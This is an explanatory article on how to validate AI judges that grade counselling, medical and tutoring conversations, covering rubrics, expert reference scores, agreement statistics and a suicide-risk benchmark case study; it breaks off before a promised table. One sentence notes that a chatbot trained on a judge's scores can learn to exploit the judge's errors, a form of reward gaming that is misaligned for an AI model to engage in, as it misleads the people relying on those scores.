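# Validity of AI judges that grade expert-supervised conversations

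## What an AI judge of conversations does and what would make its scores valid

An AI judge, also called an automated grader, is a language model prompted or trained to score a conversation against stated criteria. Counselling, medicine and teaching have long given this job to trained reviewers, who read or watch a practitioner's conversation and score it against a professional standard. They use a rubric, which lists the criteria and the score levels for each. Reviewing one therapy session often takes longer than the session did, as Pillai, Roach and colleagues point out in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), and community clinics seldom do it at scale. A judge can score thousands of transcripts in the time a supervisor needs for a few. Whether its scores deserve as much trust as a reviewer's varies a good deal from one criterion to the next.

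### Three supervised conversations

A supervised conversation is one in a field where trained reviewers score practitioners' work, whether the practitioner is a person or a chatbot.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people examine and test their own thoughts. In a session, the therapist should agree an agenda with the client, ask questions that lead the client to new conclusions, and set homework. Supervisors often rate such sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which scores eleven skills from 0 to 6. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) built a judge around that scale. The judge receives a complete ten-turn dialogue between a therapist chatbot and a simulated patient, along with the rubric and sample utterances for each skill. It returns eleven scores and four yes-or-no safety flags, including one for failing to address a crisis. Pillai and colleagues gave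 their judges harder material. Those judges had to check hour-long sessions between human therapists and people with psychotic illnesses against sixty yes-or-no items.

Medical schools assess consultations in a similar way. *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (2026) describes the French version of the exam, in which a student plays the doctor for seven to ten minutes opposite a trained actor while an examiner watches and grades. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) replaced the actor with an animated AI patient and the examiner with an AI judge that scores three skills: empowering the patient, being explicit, and empathising.

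In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge to score how tutors respond to pupils' errors. Their instructions to the judge include the example of a pupil who adds 118 and 18 and gets 126. One prompt has the model check whether the transcript contains a pupil's error, since a tutor whose pupil makes no mistakes has had no chance to handle one. If there is an error, another prompt gives the tutor 1 for asking the pupil to explain their thinking or to think again, and 0 for giving the answer or pointing out the error directly.

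People use these grades for measurement and as a training signal. Thomas and colleagues scored the sessions of human tutors to find out whether a training course had carried over into real tutoring. Huang and colleagues combined their judge's scores and safety flags into a reward, then used reinforcement learning to train the therapist chatbot to earn more of it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) relied less on expert supervision, using a language model to write a rubric of seven to twenty items for each medical question from a reference answer. When grades are used for training, the chatbot can learn to exploit an error that would only have made a measurement less precise.

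### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives a rubric, instructions and a transcript, which leaves out how the words were spoken. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, the judge had only text, while some of the human raters had taken part in the encounters and others could watch recordings that captured the clinician's tone and expression. Pillai and colleagues suspect that missing audio explains part of the gap between their judges and their experts, because a few of their items concern qualities such as an empathetic tone.

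The rubric can be a handful of broad skills or a long checklist. Each rubric item in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical test conversations, has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Either way, a rubric is written in ordinary prose, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) stresses that any ambiguity in the wording affects the training of a model that learns from the rubric.

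The instructions set the form of the judge's answer, which is usually a score with reasons or quoted evidence. The order of the score and the supporting material can affect accuracy. Pillai and colleagues compared a judge that scored first and explained afterwards with one that had to extract the relevant passages, assess them and then score. With their best-performing set-up, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on met and unmet items, where guessing gives 0.5) rose from 0.67 to 0.72. Adding a second model to criticise the draft lowered it to 0.65. Quoted evidence lets a supervisor check a score quickly. It is a weaker guide to how the model reached that score, and an explanation written after the score played no part in producing it.

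The instructions also determine whether the model grades a single answer or compares two, a distinction made in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Comparison suits someone choosing between two chatbots, but the winner may still be bad, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The order of presentation can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.

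Scoring conversations one at a time gives each an absolute score, but that score is often less reliable than the ranking. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), a study of AI programming tutors, three teaching assistants and a judge applied the same rubric and agreed on the ranking but differed in leniency. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found much the same with one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. The judge's scores followed the human ratings in direction but differed in size. A clinic can still use such scores to choose the better of two chatbots, but not to decide that everyone scoring below 3 needs extra supervision.

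A third way is to check criteria one by one. The judge in *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems for language teaching, receives the task, one criterion, the response and an expert's reference answer, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. The narrow question is meant to leave less room for the judge's taste in style. Splitting the rubric does not always help. In the study by Pillai and colleagues, it raised one small model's balanced accuracy from 0.61 with all sixty items in a single prompt to 0.72 with ten prompts of six items each, but a larger model did best with all sixty at once.

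### From essay marking to expert fields

Automatic marking of open-ended work is older than language models. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade scored school essays in the 1960s, and in 1999 the Educational Testing Service began using its e-rater program on essays for the GMAT, the business-school admission test. In both cases the developers' evidence was how closely the program's marks followed those of human markers. Zheng and colleagues applied the same test to chatbots in 2023. GPT-4's preferences between two answers matched a human's 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time; counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. But the questions covered general subjects such as writing and mathematics, and the human "experts" were mostly graduate students. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024)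 repeated the comparison with ten clinical psychologists and ten dietitians. GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 60% of the time and with the dietitians 64%, and telling it to act as an expert raised each figure by four points. The professionals agreed among themselves 72% and 75% of the time. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, so its preferences were closer to theirs than to the professionals'.

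That study was small and used 25 questions per field, single answers instead of conversations, and a model that is now old. Newer judges do better in some settings. The judge that Hasan and colleagues chose reached 0.746 against the average of the human raters, on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Individual human raters ranged from 0.596 to 0.780 against the average of the others. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports an open model that matched physicians' verdicts on HealthBench criteria slightly better than the physicians matched one another. On real hour-long therapy sessions, the best judge that Pillai and colleagues tried reached 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance, while their two experts reached 0.71. They tested fairly small models that a clinic could run on its own machines, so larger ones may well do somewhat better.

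### Reliability and validity

All of these figures measure agreement, which can be high for good or bad reasons. Two concepts from educational and psychological testing help to tell those reasons apart. Reliability is how consistently raters, or repeated runs of a judge, score the same conversations. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to AI judges, treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. For example, a judge could be good enough to pick out trainees' practice sessions for a second look but nowhere near good enough to decide who gets a licence.

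Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer fixed at one reading is perfectly consistent but measures nothing. They tested seven judges for the same fault by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence, so the verdict should have changed. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits but responded to only 31.9% of the others. The size of that gap may not carry over to therapy transcripts, but the same test can be applied to them, for example by deleting only the line in which a counsellor asks about suicide and checking whether the score changes.

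A capable AI judge can still give invalid scores if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examined a judge meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working as a team. The judge actually counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it could count an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own falsehood. Labels from three capable judges had the same problem, so rerunning the judge or using a better one would not have corrected the count.

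### The two inferences

Treating an AI judge's score as a measure of quality requires two inferences, and either can fail while the other holds. The judge-to-expert inference is that the score reflects what experts would say about the conversation. The expert-to-quality inference is that what experts say reflects quality, so that the sessions they rate higher serve the client, patient or pupil better.

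Suppose a text-based support service has a judge grade 10,000 conversations on two criteria (all numbers here are invented). The first is concrete and covers whether the helper asks directly about suicide risk, which the service requires in every conversation. The second is whether the helper responds with appropriate warmth, scored from 1 to 5. This criterion is contested, meaning that competent experts give different scores for reasons they can defend. The judge marks the suicide question as asked in 8,200 conversations and gives an average warmth score of 3.9. Two experienced supervisors then grade the same 200 conversations. They agree on whether the helper asked about suicide risk in 192 of them and give the same warmth score in 108.

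Suppose the judge gives credit for "Are you keeping yourself safe tonight?" and the supervisors do not, because a frightened person can answer it without mentioning suicide. Then the judge-to-expert inference has failed and the figure of 8,200 is too high, although the supervisors' standard may be sound. Szymanski and colleagues found a real failure of this kind. Their psychologists objected strongly to a response that gave the person a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, while GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate content. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer, fuller answers as clearer, while the psychologists wanted short answers that would not overwhelm the reader.

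This inference also depends on who the experts are. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement, 0.93 to 0.96, between a judge and the consensus of sixteen human raters. Three were physicians with relevant experience. The other thirteen were recruited online and were eligible if English was their first language. Agreement with such a panel mainly shows that the judge scores like attentive lay readers. The results from the psychologists and dietitians are a reason not to assume that professionals would score the same way.

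Suppose the judge reproduces the supervisors' warmth scores exactly, but the supervisors reward phrases like "that sounds really hard", which people in distress have come to hear as a script. The judge-to-expert inference then holds, but the scores are still a poor measure of warmth, and agreement figures cannot reveal this. *L2-Bench* reports agreement of 0.746 between its judge and a majority vote of human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance, and calls this strong evidence of validity. It is decent evidence that the judge can stand in for the vote, but it does not show whether learners get better at the language. *ExplainRoute* acknowledges that it did not measure student learning. The tutoring rule that gives 0 for pointing out an error directly raises the same issue, because a judge could apply it flawlessly and teachers could still argue about whether it is right.

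Warmth is also hard to judge because the two supervisors gave it different scores in 92 of the 200 conversations. One may want sympathy put into words, while the other may think plain speech is kinder to a wary teenager. When they disagree, the judge has no single expert score to match. The two practitioners who scored dialogues for Huang and colleagues also agreed more on some criteria than others. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.70 on homework, which is easy to spot in a transcript, and 0.37 on interpersonal effectiveness.

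Even on the suicide question, the experts' ratings may not reflect the quality of the conversation. A helper can ask it as a formality in the last message before closing the chat, and the judge and both supervisors would still mark the criterion as met.

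## Collecting expert scores that a judge can be tested against

The support service in the example above had two supervisors grade 200 conversations. Scores like theirs form the reference standard, the set of expert scores used to test a judge. If the supervisors saw only easy conversations, interpreted the rubric differently or could see the judge's scores, a good result is weak evidence that the judge grades well, and a bad result may reflect problems with the expert scores instead. Several of the most important decisions come before grading starts.

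### Choosing the conversations

A random sample is the obvious start because it resembles the conversations the judge will grade in use, but it includes few rare events. Suppose 2% of the service's 10,000 conversations involve an acute crisis (again an invented figure). A random sample of 200 will contain about four of them. If the judge gets one wrong, its success rate on crises is 75%, and if it gets two wrong, the rate is 50%, so the test is nearly useless for the conversations that matter most. The service can instead sort its conversations by risk and draw a set number from each group, which is called stratified sampling. It then has to weight each group's results by that group's share of the 10,000 conversations before it reports an overall figure.

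*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of what chatbots do when users contradict them, used a sample of this kind, in which an expert labelled 320 responses spread across models, tasks, subject areas and types of challenge. Developers who simulate users can build in this coverage from the start. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, for which clinicians set the mix of 100 simulated users: 30 at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. Simulated users let developers test crises without opening anyone's private records, provided they talk like real people in a crisis.

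The sample also needs conversations of varying quality. When nearly every conversation deserves the same score, raters can agree most of the time just by giving that score, and measures that correct for chance agreement become low and unstable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had this problem in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where three doctoral students and thirteen language models applied the same written instructions to texts from fourteen political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The students agreed more than 85% of the time in those four, but Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was below 0.45. With only 100 texts per study, changing a single label could shift alpha greatly.

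If the rare conversations are drawn only from those the judge has flagged, the sample will leave out the crises it missed. Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a simple random sample first and then adding texts on which several models disagree. They use the extra texts to find gaps in the instructions. The texts are well suited to that, but as a test set they would be harder than ordinary conversations and would make the judge look worse than it is. Conversations that helped to shape the rubric should also stay out of the final test, because they would make the judge look better than it is.

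### Writing criteria that two people can apply

If a rubric only requires the helper to "address suicide risk", each rater has to decide whether "Are you keeping yourself safe tonight?" is enough. The service could instead require the helper to mention suicide, killing oneself or ending one's life, and list the "safe tonight" question as an example that does not count. The supervisors and the judge would then have the same rule for scoring that question.

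The best evidence that wording matters this much comes from one of the fourteen tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated. Three students had to decide whether passages of advice to American leaders during Cold War crises dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with its military. With the first instructions, they reached an alpha of about 0.27. The team then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The same students coded the same texts again and reached 0.64.

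Some of that gain may have come from the coders themselves, who were the paper's three authors, had helped to write the new instructions and had read the texts before. But the models had only the written instructions, and most of the recent ones also agreed more closely with the human coders, several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. So a good part of the gain came from the wording. Two small models did worse with the longer version, and anyone planning to run a judge on a clinic's own machines should check for that.

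Precise rules can also measure the wrong thing. A rule that counts keywords is perfectly repeatable but usually misses the concept, and a rule that scores every unclear case as 0 can raise agreement while making the scores less valid. If the service defined warmth as the number of sympathetic phrases, its supervisors would agree almost perfectly but would reward scripted replies. A better criterion might be whether the helper responds to something specific that the person said, because raters can check this in the transcript and it is at least closer to warmth. Some disagreement will remain however the criterion is worded, because experts can differ on principle about what good practice is.

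### Training raters and keeping them blind

Experienced professionals can score inconsistently even when they use a rubric they designed. In *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, doctors disagreed a fair amount when they rated medical postings with their own system. The usual remedy is calibration, in which raters score practice conversations separately, compare their scores, and discuss the differences until they apply the rubric in the same way.

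Nakamura and colleagues deliberately did without those discussions, because coders who discuss hard cases can come to share interpretations that appear nowhere in the written instructions. A model that has only the instructions will then disagree with the coders, and the disagreement will look like the model's error. However, the researchers concede that their untrained coders probably agreed less than a trained team would have. The practical answer is to hold the discussions, write every decision into the rubric before the real scoring begins, and give the judge that final text.

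Skipping training also makes the test easier for a judge to pass. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, and warns that a model can pass because the humans it is compared with are weak annotators. It recommends always reporting how well the humans agreed with one another.

Once the real scoring starts, raters should work separately, without seeing each other's scores or the judge's, and without knowing which chatbot or member of staff produced the conversation. A supervisor who knows that a transcript comes from the service's own new chatbot may score it more generously or more harshly. Blinding raters in this way takes almost no effort, but it is never complete, since an experienced rater may recognise a chatbot by its style.

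Hiding the judge's scores from the experts matters most. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone and others first saw GPT-4's suggestions, which did not save time. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's own tags were scored on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and superfluous tags. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions.

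Expertise does not seem to protect people from being swayed by a model's suggestions, though crowdworkers may be easier to sway than clinicians. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators matched a model's labels 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they had its suggestions. If a clinic has its supervisors check the judge's scores, many of the scores they submit will therefore be the judge's own, however carefully they check, so the clinic can't use them as a reference standard.

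### Checking agreement along the way

Researchers should check how well raters agree while scoring is still under way. If a criterion has an unclear boundary, finding out after 30 conversations instead of 200 saves a lot of rescoring, although a change to the rubric still means scoring the first 30 again. Interim checks can also catch raters who become stricter or more lenient over time. However, raters who keep hearing how they differ may start to guess what their colleagues will say. Feedback about the rubric is safer than feedback about particular scores, and nobody should overwrite an original score after a discussion.

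These checks require more than one person to score the same conversation. Having everyone score everything gives the most information but takes the most work. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, split six people into three fixed pairs. Each pair labelled its own 30 responses, for 180 labels in total instead of 540. When two people in a fixed pair disagree often, nobody can tell which of them scores differently from the rest of the group. Rotating the pairs fixes that without adding labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used even fewer labels per response. A second expert labelled 100 of the first expert's 320 responses, without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. That is enough to estimate how consistently people can apply the scheme, but the other 220 responses have only one person's label.

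### Turning several scores into one

A majority vote suits categories, such as whether the helper asked about suicide. It is easy to explain, and one careless rater cannot change the result alone. But it treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous decision, and it needs a rule for ties. Some studies drop the split cases and test the judge only where the experts agreed, which makes the test easier. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge matched the two experts' shared label on 84% to 96% of such items for most parts of the scheme. These figures are useful for clear cases but don't measure how well the judge does where experts disagree.

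Using the most senior rater's score is quicker, and it makes sense when one person, such as a chief examiner, has authority over the standard. But it tests the judge against one person's scoring habits, including any consistent errors.

For scores on a numerical scale, such as warmth from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the mean. Averaging cancels out part of each rater's error, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* sets out, predicts how much:

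$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single rater, $n$ is the number of raters, and $\rho_n$ is the reliability of their average. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations. If it is 0.30 for one rater, 30 of every 100 units of variation reflect those differences and 70 are error. Averaging three raters does not change the 30 but cuts the error to a third, about 23, so the reliability is 30/53, or 0.56. With ten raters, the error falls to 7 and the reliability rises to 30/37, or 0.81.

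| Raters averaged | If one rater has 0.30 | If one rater has 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The right-hand column is a good reason to work on the rubric first. If clearer criteria and training could raise a single rater from 0.30 to 0.60, three raters would be as reliable as ten were before. Where such an improvement isn't possible, small panels remain unreliable. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet* suggests that even its five doctors may have been too few.

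The formula assumes that the extra raters are of the same kind as the first ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of a researcher who trains two students to judge how aggressive young children are. The researcher could train more students, so it makes sense to ask how reliable ten would be. If the raters have to be the child's parents, the question is futile because no more can be added. A service with two senior supervisors is between these cases, because it can recruit more people but they may not be as good.

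The formula also assumes that the raters err independently. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, which analyses ratings of applicants for teaching jobs, shows that adding raters shrinks only the parts of the variation that differ from one rating to the next. If every supervisor reads a transcript without hearing the caller's voice, or learned the same doubtful rule at the same workshop, averaging a hundred of their scores doesn't reduce that error. And if half the supervisors would give a conversation 1 and the other half 5, the mean will settle near 3, even though none of them would give that score. Whatever rule a team picks, it should do so before seeing how the judge scores, and it should keep the individual scores.

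### VERA-MH: a poor first trial and a better second one

The suicide-risk test mentioned above, VERA-MH, illustrates most of these choices. Spring Health, an American mental health company, leads its development. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test replies, and a judge scores the whole conversation on five dimensions. These include whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it, and guides the user towards human help.

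Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report the first trial in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated a small set of simulated conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. They chose between best practice, neutral, missed opportunity, actively damaging and not relevant, and the analysis combined neutral and missed opportunity. Pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings 43% of the time overall, ranging from 36% on whether the chatbot took appropriate action to 48% on whether it detected risk.

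The judge matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the dimension, while the clinicians matched each other on 43%. But the judge rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never used "actively damaging", which made up 7% of the clinicians' ratings. A program that always answered "best practice" would have matched 46% of the clinicians' ratings. Because this is higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, their ratings were too weak a reference standard to test the judge. The developers attributed the clinicians' disagreement to limited training and unclear boundaries between the ratings.

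Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) rebuilt nearly the whole procedure for the later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The rubric now had four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. Clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had given a valid crisis line, instead of choosing a rating for each dimension from a general description as before. The most serious problem they ticked determined the rating.

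After training and calibration, six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience scored 90 new conversations between ten user profiles and three chatbots. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, in changing combinations, rated each conversation independently without being told which chatbot it involved. After every 30 conversations, the team calculated agreement and gave the raters general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three. Agreement fell only slightly, but it might have fallen further without the feedback.

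The reference score was the rating that at least two of the three clinicians gave. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings and split two to one on 113. In the one case where all three differed, the psychologist's rating was used. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha against this consensus was 0.81, and the three other models tested scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Against the psychologists' ratings alone, GPT-4o reached 0.80, but this adds little evidence because the psychologist differed from the consensus on only 7 of the 450 ratings.

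The judge also no longer avoided the worst rating, which GPT-4o gave 22% of the time and the clinicians 24%. But mistakes matter most at this rating, and the judges missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 cases where the consensus gave it, depending on the model.

### How far the second result can be trusted

Agreement among the clinicians improved greatly by any measure. In the second study, their ratings differed in 229 of 1,350 pairs and matched in the other 83%, up from 43%. The cause is much less clear, because the rubric, the form, the training, the conversations and the judge had all changed. Belli and colleagues (2026) credit the item-by-item structure with making clinicians more consistent and cite the second study as evidence, but that study had no group of clinicians who rated the same conversations without the form. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits what Nakamura and colleagues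 found when the same coders reread the same texts under clearer instructions. Spring Health could test it by training two groups in the same way and giving the form to only one.

The form may also have created a new kind of disagreement, because a single item can move a dimension from the best rating to the worst. A clinician who overlooks one sentence can then end up at the opposite extreme from a colleague. The most common disagreement between clinicians was between best practice and high potential for harm, which accounted for 63 of the 229 disagreements.

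All six raters worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an employer's procedures and habits of risk management may have raised their agreement. Clinicians from a public hospital or a crisis line might well rate the same conversations differently. Bentley and colleagues were also employees with equity in Spring Health, which has a commercial interest in the test. Mathew, in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, reports that the company's own AI system scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH and 82 after changes, and presents this to employers and health plans as an advantage over general-purpose chatbots. None of this makes the ratings wrong, and because the team has published the conversations, ratings and code, outside clinicians could score the same 90 conversations and see whether they reach the same consensus.

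In the headline comparison, 0.81 measures the judge's agreement with a majority vote of clinicians, while 0.77 measures agreement between individual clinicians. The vote removes some of the individual error, so almost any competent rater will score higher against it than against individuals. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the judge agrees with clinicians better than they agree with each other.

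Bentley and colleagues also report a fairer figure, which treats GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the three clinicians. Alpha was 0.76 for all four raters and 0.77 for the clinicians alone. Half of the pairs among the four raters are pairs of clinicians, so alpha could stay high even if GPT-4o agreed less with the clinicians, but the raw counts are also close. GPT-4o differed from individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 pairs, and the clinicians differed from one another in 229. On these conversations, GPT-4o therefore agreed with a clinician about as often as another clinician did, which is a good result, though more modest than 0.81 suggests.

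Results were mixed on whether the conversations resemble real ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. Some raters said the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' impression of the suicide risk matched the script in 72% of ratings, and in nearly all the others they saw less risk than the script intended. Their impression of how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the script in only 37% of ratings. The ten profiles therefore did not reliably produce the planned range of cases, including the guarded users whose risk is hardest to detect.

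Low realism scores are hard to interpret, however. Belli and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians may be comparing these users with therapy clients, but people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than in therapy. The study had no transcripts of real people using chatbots, which would be a better comparison.

The judge's agreement with the consensus also varied with the chatbot, from 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Both figures are rough because each is based on 30 conversations. GPT-4o was also grading its own conversations, though the clinicians agreed with each other most on those too. VERA-MH now uses 100 user profiles and a sequence of up to 35 questions, in which each answer determines what comes next. The clinicians' 90 scored conversations come from the older version, and Bentley and colleagues say the newer versions will need their own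 validation.

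## Measuring whether the judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other

Once a team has expert scores, it can compare them with the judge's scores on the same conversations. Researchers use at least half a dozen statistics for this, and the same judge can look excellent on one and poor on another.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Percent agreement is the share of conversations on which two raters give the same score. Suppose the support service tests its judge on 100 conversations, grading whether the helper asked about suicide risk (the numbers are invented again). The judge and a supervisor both pass the helper in 85 conversations and both fail the helper in 3. Only the judge passes the helper in 6 others, and only the supervisor does in the last 6. Their percent agreement is therefore 88%.

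But each of them passes 91 of the 100, so they would agree often even if neither had read a word. Two raters who each handed out 91 passes at random would agree on 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 of the conversations, or 83.6%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

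Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the sample instead contained 44 joint passes and 44 joint fails, with the same 12 disagreements, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

| | Few fails | Half fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 44 |
| Both fail | 3 | 44 |
| Only the judge passes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the supervisor passes | 6 | 6 |
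| Agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 84% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Supervisor's fails that the judge found | 3 of 9 | 44 of 50 |

The common complaint that kappa is unfair to judges tested on lopsided samples is partly right here. A judge that was right on 80 of the 91 passes and 8 of the 9 fails would also agree with the supervisor 88% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.51. So roughly half of the fall from 0.76 to 0.27 comes from the make-up of the sample, and the rest comes from a real weakness in the judge, which missed six of the nine fails.

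Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. If all 12 disagreements were conversations that the supervisor failed and the judge passed, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.30, even though the judge would miss 12 of the supervisor's 15 fails. The four counts at the top of the table show the direction of the errors.

Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for fails and passes, is a common choice for long checklists of yes-or-no items. The F1 for each grade is twice the number of items that both raters gave that grade, divided by the same doubled number plus the number of disagreements. In the sample with few fails, the F1 is 6/(6 + 12), or 0.33, for fails and 170/(170 + 12), or 0.93, for passes. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.63, with the nine fails counting as much as the 91 passes. It doesn't correct for chance, so someone who graded evenly split items by tossing a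 coin would score about 0.5.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used macro-F1 to test judges on answers to Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 AI models, which gave 82,500 pairs of decisions. Macro-F1 between the two groups averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model that wrote the answers. Since the physicians marked about half the criteria as met, that average corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.54. A GPT-5.1 judge averaged 0.76 against the two groups, close to their agreement with each other, but it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A hospital that used this judge to report how many criteria its chatbot met would give a figure at least 14 points lower than its own doctors would. A small model that the team had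 trained on physicians' decisions scored 0.83 against the physicians, higher than the two groups scored against each other.

### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa suits unordered categories, but on a 1-to-5 scale for warmth it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as seriously as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps larger penalties. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for a gap of one level, 4 for two levels and 16 for four. Weighted kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Because one-level gaps are penalized so lightly, a judge can have a high weighted kappa and still put many conversations on the wrong side of a pass mark.

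Krippendorff's alpha, from the previous section, has the same form, with observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if all the raters' scores were pooled and reassigned at random. It works for categories or scales, for any number of raters, and when different people have scored different conversations, so it suits the rotating panels that clinics usually have to use. But a group's alpha is a kind of average, so one poor rater among several good ones can go unnoticed.

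For numerical scores, researchers often report Pearson's correlation, which is high when the judge's scores rise and fall in step with the expert's, even if one set is consistently higher. If a supervisor gives four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 for warmth and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two disagree by a point on every conversation.

| Measure | Result |
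|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 |
| Kappa | −0.23 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |

All of these are correct. The judge ranks the conversations in the same order as the supervisor, but a cut-off of 3 would flag two of them using the supervisor's scores and only one using the judge's.

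The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is an estimate of reliability in the same sense as in the Spearman–Brown formula. It has two main versions:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E}$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

$MS_R$ is the variation between conversations, $MS_C$ is the variation between the raters' average scores, $MS_E$ is what remains, $n$ is the number of conversations and $k$ is the number of raters. The last term in the second formula lowers the ICC when one rater is more lenient than another. In the example, $MS_R$ is 3.33, $MS_C$ is 2 and $MS_E$ is 0, so the consistency version is 3.33/3.33 and the agreement version is 3.33/4.33. If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.9" without naming the version, a clinic can't tell whether that figure accounts for differences in leniency.

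Like alpha, both versions can be very low when the conversations are all of similar quality, because $MS_R$ is then small.

### Good rankings and lenient scores

Uniform leniency is common in practice. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MentalAlign-70k, built from 1,000 messages by people seeking mental health support. Each message had ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes without knowing who had written them. Four AI judges did the same, each producing 70,000 ratings. The paper classes guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety as cognitive attributes, and empathy, helpfulness and understanding as affective ones. The table gives the range across the four judges.

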